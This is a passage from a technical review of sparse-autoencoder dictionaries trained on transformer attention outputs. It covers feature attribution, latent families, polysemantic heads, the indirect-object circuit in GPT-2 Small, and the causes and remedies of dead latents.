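DFA ends at the value vectors of one layer. Those vectors come from the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier contributions, so the attribution can continue backwards. Kissane and colleagues call this **recursive direct feature attribution**. It fixes the attention weights and the LayerNorm scales and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an attention latent that is active at some position, and split its activation by source token.
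2. At an important source token, use a residual-stream SAE to split the contribution further, into one part per residual latent plus an error term.
3. Split each residual latent's part by where it came from: the token embedding, the position embedding, or the output of an earlier attention or MLP sublayer.
4. Split an earlier attention output into the latents of that layer's attention dictionary, choose one, and return to the first step.

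The method can assign a total to an MLP's output but can't trace it back to the MLP's inputs, because the hidden neurons are not linear in their inputs. For example, if a neuron outputs the amount by which the sum of its inputs exceeds 1.5, two inputs of 1 give 0.5 but either one alone gives 0, so there is no unique way to divide the 0.5 between them. Fixing the attention weights makes an attention sublayer linear, but no equivalent step makes an MLP linear without changing its computation.

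One of their examples shows how much this can matter. It starts from a layer-10 latent at the last token of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from the word "is", compared with 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is" leads to a layer-2 attention latent that activates on tokens after "Dave", which suggests that the model first copied information about the name to "is" and then carried it to the end. But the largest upstream contribution to the residual latent they followed was 3.14 from the layer-5 MLP output, which the method doesn't explain. The layer-2 attention output contributed 2.61.

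### Results by layer

Kissane and colleagues scored each dictionary on sparsity, on loss recovered, and on the share of latents that they judged interpretable. Layers count from zero, and the last column is a 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share:

| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
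| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
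| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The L0 column is weak evidence of how many features each layer computes, because the training targets were generally an L0 of about 20 and 80% of the loss recovered. These targets were chosen to match the MLP dictionary of Bricken and colleagues.

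For the interpretability column, two of the paper's authors inspected 30 random live latents per layer. For each latent, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, a sample of weaker activations, the output tokens it promoted, and its attribution to heads and source tokens. A latent passed only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and throughout the weaker sample. The percentages cover only latents that activated at least once in 100,000 inputs, not the whole dictionary.

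A sample of 30 latents is enough to show large differences but not small ones. Layers 4 and 8 almost certainly differ, since their intervals don't overlap, but layers 8 and 9 may not. In layers 8 and 11 and in Gemma-2B, the interval extends below 50%, so the sample doesn't establish that most live latents there are interpretable. The average over GPT-2 Small's 12 layers is 80%, based on about 360 latents, which would put the sampling error at roughly four percentage points either way.

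The intervals don't cover errors of judgement. Friedman and colleagues argue that top-activating texts often lead to incomplete explanations, because these texts don't show what switches a latent off. Some latents have "distractors", earlier tokens that attract the head's attention and lower the latent's activation. Friedman and colleagues found distractor effects for more than a quarter of their per-head latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Someone who reads only the top-activating texts would probably miss these effects.

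Average loss can also hide failures on particular tasks. Kissane and colleagues tested their dictionaries on sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store, John gives something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Inserting the dictionary for any one of layers 1 to 6 left the model's preference for the right name about as strong as before. The dictionaries for layers 0, 7 and 8 each weakened it noticeably, even though the layer-0 dictionary had the best loss recovered in the table. Those for the last three layers strengthened the preference, but changed the model's overall predictions so much that Kissane and colleagues suspect the dictionaries were breaking something.

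### Three families of latents

In every model they studied, Kissane and colleagues kept finding latents of three kinds.

An **induction latent** activates on a repeated token and promotes one specific continuation. For example, if "black" is followed by "board" in a text and "black" appears again later, the model can use the earlier pair to predict "board".

**Local context latents** are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end. One in GELU-2L activates in questions that begin with "Which" and promotes the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, which illustrates why the dictionary is trained on all the heads together. Among source tokens, "Which" alone accounts for over half of the variance, and for over 95% when the activation is above 2.

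**High-level context latents** stay active for most of a text, with no clear end point. One activates in texts about pets and promotes words such as "dog" and "canine". A single head can contribute most of this latent's activation by attending to earlier words about pets and copying information from them.

All three involve moving information from earlier tokens. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) caution that they knew from previous research what kinds of latents to expect. This made familiar kinds easier to spot, so they are probably overrepresented in the paper's account.

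### The "board" latent

Kissane and colleagues studied one induction latent in GELU-2L in detail. They hypothesized that it activates on a repeated token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, and that it predicts "board" will come next again.

To test **specificity**, they wrote a simple rule that detects this pattern and compared it with the latent's activations. When the latent was strongly active, the pattern was nearly always present. Weak activations included many false positives, but most of the latent's total activation still came from true cases of the pattern. Some of the false positives were approximate repetitions that the rule was too strict to catch. Others may occur because the dictionary is too small. It has about 16,000 latents for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so several latents may have to combine to represent a feature that has no latent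 of its own.

To test **sensitivity**, they looked for places where the rule detected the pattern but the latent was inactive. They found 68 in a million tokens and checked them all by hand. In these cases "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because a stronger repetition pointed to a different token. This suggests that the latent tracks when "board" is likely to come next by induction, which is narrower than the rule. The miss rate depends on how often the pattern occurred, since 68 misses would be most of 100 occurrences but fewer than 1% of 10,000.

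They also ruled out two other explanations. The latent could have responded to any repetition, but on random repeated tokens it activated only where "board" was due. It could also have activated whenever the model predicted "board", so they tested it on a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk". The latent stayed inactive until they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

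The latent's causes and effects fit the hypothesis too. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, both counted from zero), already known to be an induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in the latent's activation. When the variance was divided by source token, earlier "board" tokens explained most of it, and more than 99.9% when the activation was above 5. The latent also promotes "board" more than any other output token. When Kissane and colleagues removed the latent from the reconstruction, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

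They then searched the dictionary for similar latents and found 586 in which head 1.6 had a share of at least 60%. For each one, they took the token it promoted most and checked 200 texts containing that token. The latent had to stay off the first time a pair of tokens ending in that token appeared, and activate when the pair's first token appeared again. Of the candidates, 450 did this in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 latents in which head 1.6 had a share below 10%. The check is fairly convincing because it uses activations, whereas the search used only decoder weights. In a similar search in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* found 158 candidates, of which 117 passed.

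The 586 candidates make up about 5% of the live latents in the GELU-2L dictionary. If a model has an induction feature for every token in its vocabulary, 16,384 latents are too few for this family of features alone. Kissane and colleagues warn that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if there are many such families.

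## What did attention-output dictionaries reveal about individual heads?

Kissane and colleagues also used head shares to describe heads instead of latents. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, they took the ten latents in which that head had the largest share and looked for a common theme. Only 14 heads had a theme that covered all ten latents, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do at least two different jobs.

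### The survey of 144 heads

One of the authors, Robert Krzyzanowski, inspected every head and sorted the results as follows:

| Judgement on the ten latents | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything more mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row. Treating the eight near misses as single-purpose would lower it to 85%.

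The labels often agreed with earlier studies, even though Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know in advance which heads those studies had described. For example, Krzyzanowski labeled heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 as induction heads, and head 4.11 as one that attends to the previous token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), which doesn't use SAEs, also reports high induction scores for 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10.

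The survey also found some new roles. For example, all ten latents for head 8.1 involve attending to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and promoting the same preposition.

Whether a head counts as having one job or several depends on how broadly a job is defined. Head 8.1's latents cover several prepositions, and Krzyzanowski grouped them as one behaviour. The ten latents for head 5.10 all track the topic of the text, but some of the topics are unrelated, so the head was labelled polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues admit that one could just as well call it a general "context" head.

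### What ten latents can show

Kissane and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the number of polysemantic heads. They reason that one unrelated latent rules out a single purpose, while ten related latents are only weak evidence for one. If a head has a second purpose that accounts for a tenth of its latents, a random sample of ten would miss it 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Choosing the latents with the highest shares could make a miss more likely if the main purpose dominates the ranking.

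But the survey can also overcount jobs. The annotator may overlook a theme that connects ten latents, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, or the dictionary may have learned a misleading latent. A head may also contribute little to the latents in its top ten. Head 1.8, for instance, has only very small shares even in its top latents, so those latents probably reflect the other heads in the layer more. The share also leaves out the effect of $W_O$, which can change the ranking. The 90% is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a lower bound.

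A slower alternative uses direct feature attribution to rank latents by how much of the variance in their activation a head explains. The two rankings were similar for most of the heads the team compared, but not for head 8.5. The team recommends the slower method to anyone repeating the survey.

The ranking also ignores how often a latent activates, so one that fires once in 50,000 tokens counts as much as one that fires on every tenth token. The survey therefore gives an idea of the range of a head's jobs but not of how much each one matters. It also covers at most 1,440 of the about 344,000 latents in the 12 dictionaries, less than half a percent. Ranking by share favours latents that depend mostly on one head. Some heads with a known role in the indirect-object task, described below, had no latents for that role in their top ten, probably because the task is a small part of what those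 heads do.

### Testing head 10.2 without a dictionary

Kissane and colleagues checked one polysemantic head by other means. The top latents for head 10.2 suggested two unrelated jobs:

- **Digit copying:** after "Image 2/8" earlier in a text, the head promotes "8" when the model reaches "Image 5/".
- **URL completion:** the head promotes plausible random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/".

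They wrote a synthetic dataset for each task, ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10 in turn by removing its output, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. A misleading dictionary could not have produced this result, so it is stronger evidence than the ten latents alone.

The test leaves some room for doubt. It compares 10.2 only with other heads in the same layer, and as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does. The two tasks might also share some mechanism. The test is a single example out of 130 heads. The team tried to check other heads on ordinary text and got messier results, partly because their first descriptions of what those heads do were too broad.

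### One job or many in larger models

The best evidence from a larger model comes from Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for studying heads that they applied to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They describe one early-layer head with three jobs:

- When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first.
- It does the same for long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".
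- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. This check is more detailed than the one on head 10.2 because it covers what the head computes in each case, not only whether the head matters. Even so, the descriptions missed that the head attends strongly within years only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that Luger and colleagues found only by trying every year in a fixed prompt.

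Their second example casts more doubt on the survey's method. Earlier work had found a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the same head also helps with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers. A different set of features is active in each case, so an annotator looking at the top latents could easily conclude that the head has several unrelated jobs. But the head's key weights map several of these features to nearly the same direction, even though they are almost perpendicular in the residual stream. These features all seem to mark the relevant content, which the head then copies. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general job, though they aren't fully convinced.

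Luger and colleagues also explain why a dictionary might make a head look more polysemantic than it is. A head can write along many directions but each latent writes along only one, so a general operation such as "copy whatever came next" splits into many latents. In the GELU-2L model, one induction head produced hundreds of latents, each for a different token. Anyone who knows about induction will recognise these as parts of one operation, but an unfamiliar operation split the same way would probably look like many unrelated ones.

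Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small may be an example. *Copy Suppression* argues that this head has one main role across all of the model's training text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head lowers that token's score. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. Kissane and colleagues found a latent of this kind that depends mainly on 10.7, but they don't include the head in their list of notable heads. Measuring impact over the whole training distribution gives common behaviours more weight, which the ten-latent ranking doesn't do.

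Even without a dictionary, the number of jobs a head appears to have depends on the categories used to count them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their attention while the model reads novels. He used twelve kinds of target, such as the previous token or an earlier copy of the current one, and excluded "sink" tokens, which a head attends to when it has nothing to retrieve. The median head gave its most common kind of target only 23% of its attention, and just one head came close to having a single kind. But when Oskin merged the twelve kinds into four families, 191 heads gave almost all their attention to one family, local reading. These figures describe where heads attend, not what they copy from there, so they can't directly confirm the 90%.

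Two other results add to the evidence, and it is now fairly safe to say that many heads have more than one use. In translation experiments with EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads serve several relations between words. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examined an image model and found its heads barely more specialised than random groups of dimensions. None of these studies repeats the ten-latent survey, so the 90% figure still comes from GPT-2 Small alone.

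### Long and short prefixes in induction heads

Language models tend to have many induction heads, which seem redundant if they all do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues compared the top ten latents for each head and noticed that those for 5.1 activated when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. For example, the latent would promote C after "A B C … A B". The latents for 5.5 mostly needed only one matching token, as in "B C … B".

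They tested this without SAEs, using sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that followed the earlier match. With a one-token match, the score was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for head 5.5. Both scores rose as the match got longer, but head 5.1's jumped above 0.7 once at least two tokens matched.

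Next, they took real examples of long matches from the training data and replaced the first A with a random token, which left only B to match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The edit leaves B and C in place, so head 5.1 must depend on more than the last token.

Two further checks support this hypothesis. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token rises sharply for longer matches, while 5.5's stays about the same. In a random sample of training text, when either head attends substantially to a token, 5.1 is mostly following a long match and 5.5 a one-token match. This is probably the survey's most convincing result, because the dictionaries only suggested the hypothesis and four tests that don't depend on them support it.

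Work on larger models confirms that context length matters but suggests that the division into two types is less sharp. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found 107 heads that gave at least three times their usual attention to a token following a one-token match. For longer matches, attention increased by a factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and declined in one. So most induction heads attend at least somewhat more strongly when the match is longer, as both heads in GPT-2 Small do, and 5.1 may just be an extreme case. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a two-layer induction circuit, the scale of the attention weights determines how strongly the head favors long matches, so intermediate cases are possible.

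*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer split in three Qwen2.5 models and reproduced the results in four other models. One prompt mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, then refers back to the Alamo and ends with "San". Head 19.3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio", the right continuation, while head 2.3 attended about equally to both. Heads that used context were generally in later layers than heads that ignored it. Layer depth can't explain the split in GPT-2 Small, where both heads are in layer 5.

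Saanum and colleagues also investigated where the context comes from. They ablated head 13.4, which attends to the previous token, and an induction head in the next layer almost completely lost the ability to choose the right token. It still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. Head 5.1 may similarly rely on earlier heads. Direct feature attribution wouldn't reveal this reliance because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

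### The indirect-object circuit

Kissane and colleagues' other case study is on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentences about John, Mary and the store. The subject, John, is named twice, and the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

The task became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) mapped the heads that GPT-2 Small uses for it. The circuit works roughly like this:

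1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence.
3. There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".
4. The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises its score.

The real circuit is more complicated than this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also lists backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are ablated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the same main types of head in Pythia-160M, so the circuit isn't unique to GPT-2 Small.

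Sources disagree about how well GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the model preferred the indirect object to the subject only 57% of the time, and concluded that it can't solve the task. Different prompts may explain the gap. Kissane and colleagues report effects averaged over their own prompts, so their results may not hold for every phrasing of the task.

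The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and a "positional signal" that indicates where that name first appeared. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the original study manipulated these two signals separately and modelled the logit difference as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight, but the original study didn't establish whether it represents the name's absolute position in the text, its distance from the repetition, or something else.

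### Searching for the positional signal

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads. They replaced the layer's attention output with the dictionary's latents plus the reconstruction error, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Then they zeroed one latent at a time at the second "John" and recorded the effect on the logit difference. Hundreds of latents were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had little effect by comparison. The same three latents stood out when they changed only what the S-inhibition heads receive from each latent.

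All three latents activate on repeated tokens. Two matter when the repeated name first appeared just before "and", like John in "John and Mary", and the third matters when it first appeared just after "and", like John in "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues found similar latents in layers 3 and 6. This suggested that the positional signal is whether the repeated name followed "and" the first time.

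To test the idea without SAEs, they ran the model on an altered prompt, recorded the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted these into a run on the original prompt. They scored the result as the share of the logit difference recovered:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{altered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}$$

Here $\text{LD}_{\text{altered}}$ is the logit difference with the inserted outputs, and $\text{LD}_{\text{zero}}$ is the logit difference with zeros in their place. A score of 100% means the alteration did no harm, and 0% means it was as harmful as setting the outputs to zero.

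In the first test, they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the subject. This altered the names' absolute positions and the distance between the repetitions, but not which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The model kept 93% of the logit difference. In the second test, they replaced only the word "and" with "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

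The first test rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal. But it keeps the order of the names, so the signal could still have been which name came first. The second test also keeps the order, and the large drop shows that order alone isn't enough.

They tried five other replacements for "and" as well:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
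| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

The average is about 42%, so "alongside" was a typical choice. But the range suggests that Kissane and colleagues overstate the case when they say that only position relative to "and" determines the signal. "Plus", the closest in meaning, preserves over two-thirds of the effect, and the layer 3 latent also responds to "or". The signal may concern conjunctions in general, with "and" as the most common case. Some of the drop could also come from odd phrasing, since "John including Mary went to the store" is unnatural English. But odd phrasing wouldn't explain why "with", which reads naturally, still loses more than half of the effect.

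Other work offers some independent support. Kissane and colleagues mention that Ge and colleagues (2024) also found latents related to "and" in this task, and that Keith Wynroe separately made related observations.

### How later heads use the signal

Kissane and colleagues then traced the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the attention scores of name-mover head 9.9. They decomposed the query side with the attention dictionary and the key side with a residual-stream dictionary, so they could split each score into contributions from pairs of latents. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the attention to the second name. All the terms involving a reconstruction error together explained about 15%.

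When John is the repeated name, the pairs act differently depending on the order of the names. With "Mary and John", they reduce attention to "John", as the term "S-inhibition" implies. With "John and Mary", they instead increase attention to "Mary", the right answer.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) also found, without using SAEs, that a few components account for most of the attention scores in this task. They split each head's scores in GPT-2 Small into 64 components, using the singular vectors of the head's combined query and key weights. Usually 20 or fewer components were enough to approximate a score, and often only two or three. This makes it less likely that the small number of important pairs is an artefact of the dictionaries, though they didn't test what those pairs mean.

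Kissane and colleagues couldn't trace the whole circuit this way, because the dictionaries were poor for layer 0 and for the layers with S-inhibition and name-mover heads. They suspect that the later layers need a separate latent for each name, and that many of these are too rare for the dictionaries to have learned.

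## Why do attention-output dictionaries have so many dead latents?

Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, at an L0 of 64. Over 10 million tokens, 55% of the latents were dead on the attention output (after $W_O$), compared with 8% on the residual stream. They argue this happens because attention outputs vary in comparatively few directions, so a latent that starts in a random direction often has little to respond to.

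Dead latents also occur outside attention. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90% of latents die without preventive measures, and Cunningham and colleagues found many dead latents in dictionaries for hidden MLP neurons, even with no sparsity penalty. But a gap this large under identical training settings suggests that the activations matter too.

### Effective rank

To count the directions in which a site's activations vary, Wang and colleagues collect 10 million activation vectors, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ of the resulting matrix. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The **effective rank** is the exponential of the entropy of these values after they are scaled to sum to one:

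$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Suppose a site has four dimensions. If all four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4, and if only one is nonzero, it is 1. With singular values of 8, 4, 2 and 2, their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the effective rank is about 3.4, or 84% of the full dimension.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank is about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. At layer 15, about a quarter of the singular values of attention outputs are below 1% of the largest one, while none are that small at the other two sites. An effective rank of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the other 40% of directions are empty.

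A second measurement shows how much the model depends on the weaker directions. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest directions at a site and counted how many were needed to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the site. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of the dimensions, MLP outputs 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is probably wider than these percentages show, because the remaining 1% is a larger increase in loss for the residual stream than for the other two sites.

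The pattern mostly holds in other models. These are the effective ranks for the middle layer, as a share of the full dimension:

| Model | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Mostly English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | Mostly English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mostly English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
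| Qwen3-8B | Code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mostly English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs are below MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream is lowest in two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream can have low rank on narrow datasets such as code. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which was measured on a broad mixture of text.

### How attention loses dimensions

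Some of the compression is already in $z$. Wang and colleagues found that the spread of the attention output closely follows that of $z$ along the strongest directions, and that the steep drop in spread among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W_O$.

They also offer an intuitive reason, which is that the heads' outputs overlap. Each of the 32 heads in a Llama layer can write to at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so the heads fill all 4,096 only if they never overlap. For example, two heads that write to two dimensions each, with one in common, cover only three. This is the same fact as the compression by $W_O$, because if heads overlap, some combinations of their outputs cancel when $W_O$ adds them.

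If low rank causes dead latents, dictionaries trained on $z$ should have fewer of them. The paper's experiments don't include such dictionaries, so this is still a prediction. Kissane and colleagues still found dead latents in their $z$ dictionaries, which they excluded from their interpretability ratings, even though they periodically reinitialised rarely active latents in most of the dictionaries. Some of the extra live latents might also describe only variation that $W_O$ nearly removes.

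### Dead latents across sites and settings

Wang and colleagues next compared effective rank with the number of dead latents across the Llama Scope dictionaries with 32,768 latents. Low effective rank and many dead latents occurred at the same sites, which were the attention output at every layer and the MLP output at the last two layers.

He et al., who trained those dictionaries, used no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents because they considered them "rarely an issue". They published activation frequencies only for the residual SAEs, which may be why the problem at the attention sites went unnoticed.

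The Llama Scope comparison uses a single sparsity level, so Wang and colleagues also trained their own SAEs at three sparsity levels and three dictionary sizes. These are the shares of dead latents with 32,768 latents:

| Site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7 residual | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
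| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15 residual | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23 residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At each layer, attention has far more dead latents than the residual stream at the same L0, and this also holds at the other two dictionary sizes. Larger dictionaries have a greater share of dead latents. For layer 7 attention at an L0 of 32, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the number of live latents only from about 2,500 to 3,900.

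But effective rank can't fully explain dead latents. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one dictionary has 46% dead latents and the other has 0.3%. At an L0 of 128, layer 23 attention has more dead latents than layer 15 attention, even though its effective rank is higher. The sparsity setting also has a large effect. Quadrupling L0 cut the share of dead latents at layer 15 attention from 80% to 26% on the same activations, so readers can infer little about a site from this share without knowing the L0 and dictionary size.

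### Starting latents where the data varies

The proposed remedy, **active subspace initialisation**, changes only the starting weights:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and find the directions along which they vary most.
2. Keep the top 768 of these, out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Together they span the active subspace.
3. Give every latent a random decoder direction, then project it onto the active subspace.
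4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train as usual. Nothing keeps the latents in the subspace afterwards.

Any number of directions from 256 to 2,048 worked. As a control, Wang and colleagues started the latents in random subspaces, which made the results worse on every metric. The benefit therefore comes from the particular directions rather than from starting in fewer dimensions.

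They compared the method with plain TopK training and with AuxK, the usual auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to predict whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. These are the results for layer 15 attention with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50:

| Method | Dead latents | Normalised error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
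| Active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The new method is best on all three measures, and the differences are much larger than the variation across 15 random seeds. However, reviving half of the dictionary lowers delta loss by only about 6%. The dead latents waste a lot of memory but have little effect on performance.

The number of dead latents is also a poor measure of quality on its own. At layer 7, active subspace initialisation had lower reconstruction error than AuxK, even though it left 5,308 latents dead and AuxK left only 98. AuxK seems to keep alive many latents that contribute little.

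Latents from the two starting points scored about the same for interpretability in a blind rating, though the sample was only about 50 from each. The error within the weak directions was also nearly identical, which suggests that the method does not neglect them.

The method fails when training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces the number. Wang and colleagues observed that latents drift out of the active subspace early in training, before activations become sparse. Llama Scope used this kind of schedule, going from 4,096 active latents to 50 over the first tenth of training. The method therefore probably would not have helped Llama Scope's dictionaries, which first revealed the correlation, unless He and colleagues had also changed the schedule. A possible workaround is to train on only the strongest directions until L0 reaches its target, then continue in the full space.

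### Initialisation or optimiser?

The paper reports that the share of dead latents in a dictionary of about a million fell from 87% to below 1% with the new initialisation and a different optimiser, SparseAdam.

The standard optimiser, Adam, updates each weight using running averages of its past gradients. If a latent is inactive for a long time, these averages become stale. When it next activates, the update can be far too large and immediately make the latent inactive again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages and the weights only when the gradient isn't zero.

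With 32,768 latents, the new initialisation alone was enough at layer 15. At the largest sizes, it left fewer dead latents than plain TopK but more than AuxK, and the share fell below 1% only when SparseAdam was added. The 87% figure is therefore evidence for the initialisation and SparseAdam combined. The scaling comparison includes plain TopK, AuxK, and the new initialisation with and without SparseAdam. It doesn't include SparseAdam with ordinary random initialisation, so we can't tell from it how much the optimiser achieves alone.

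The need for a different optimiser also suggests that low rank isn't the only reason latents die in very large dictionaries, since stale averages in the optimiser could kill latents at any site.

### A second explanation: activation offsets

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives a different reason why latents can be dead before training starts. In some models, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant on every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that entry, the entry adds about −10 to its pre-activation on every input, and the latent may never activate. A latent with a weight of +0.01 activates on every input.

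More generally, if $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ the latent's encoder weights, the value before the activation function splits into a constant and a part that depends on the input:

$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x - \mu)$$

The relative size of the two parts depends on $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, where $\sigma$ here is the vector of standard deviations of the individual entries. For random starting weights, the expected share of latents that stay below zero on all of $N$ inputs is

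$$\Phi(-C/\gamma), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. At $\gamma = 1$ almost no latents are dead, at $\gamma = 5$ about 20% are, and the share approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK makes matters worse because a latent must also beat its competitors. At $\gamma = 5$, a similar formula predicts that about 94% of 8,192 latents never reach the top 64.

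Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including protein, vision and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second. Simon and colleagues removed the offset by initialising a shared bias, which the SAE subtracts from every input, at the centre of the activations. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this reduced dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Without this initialisation, training has to move the bias there, which can take longer than any practical training run.

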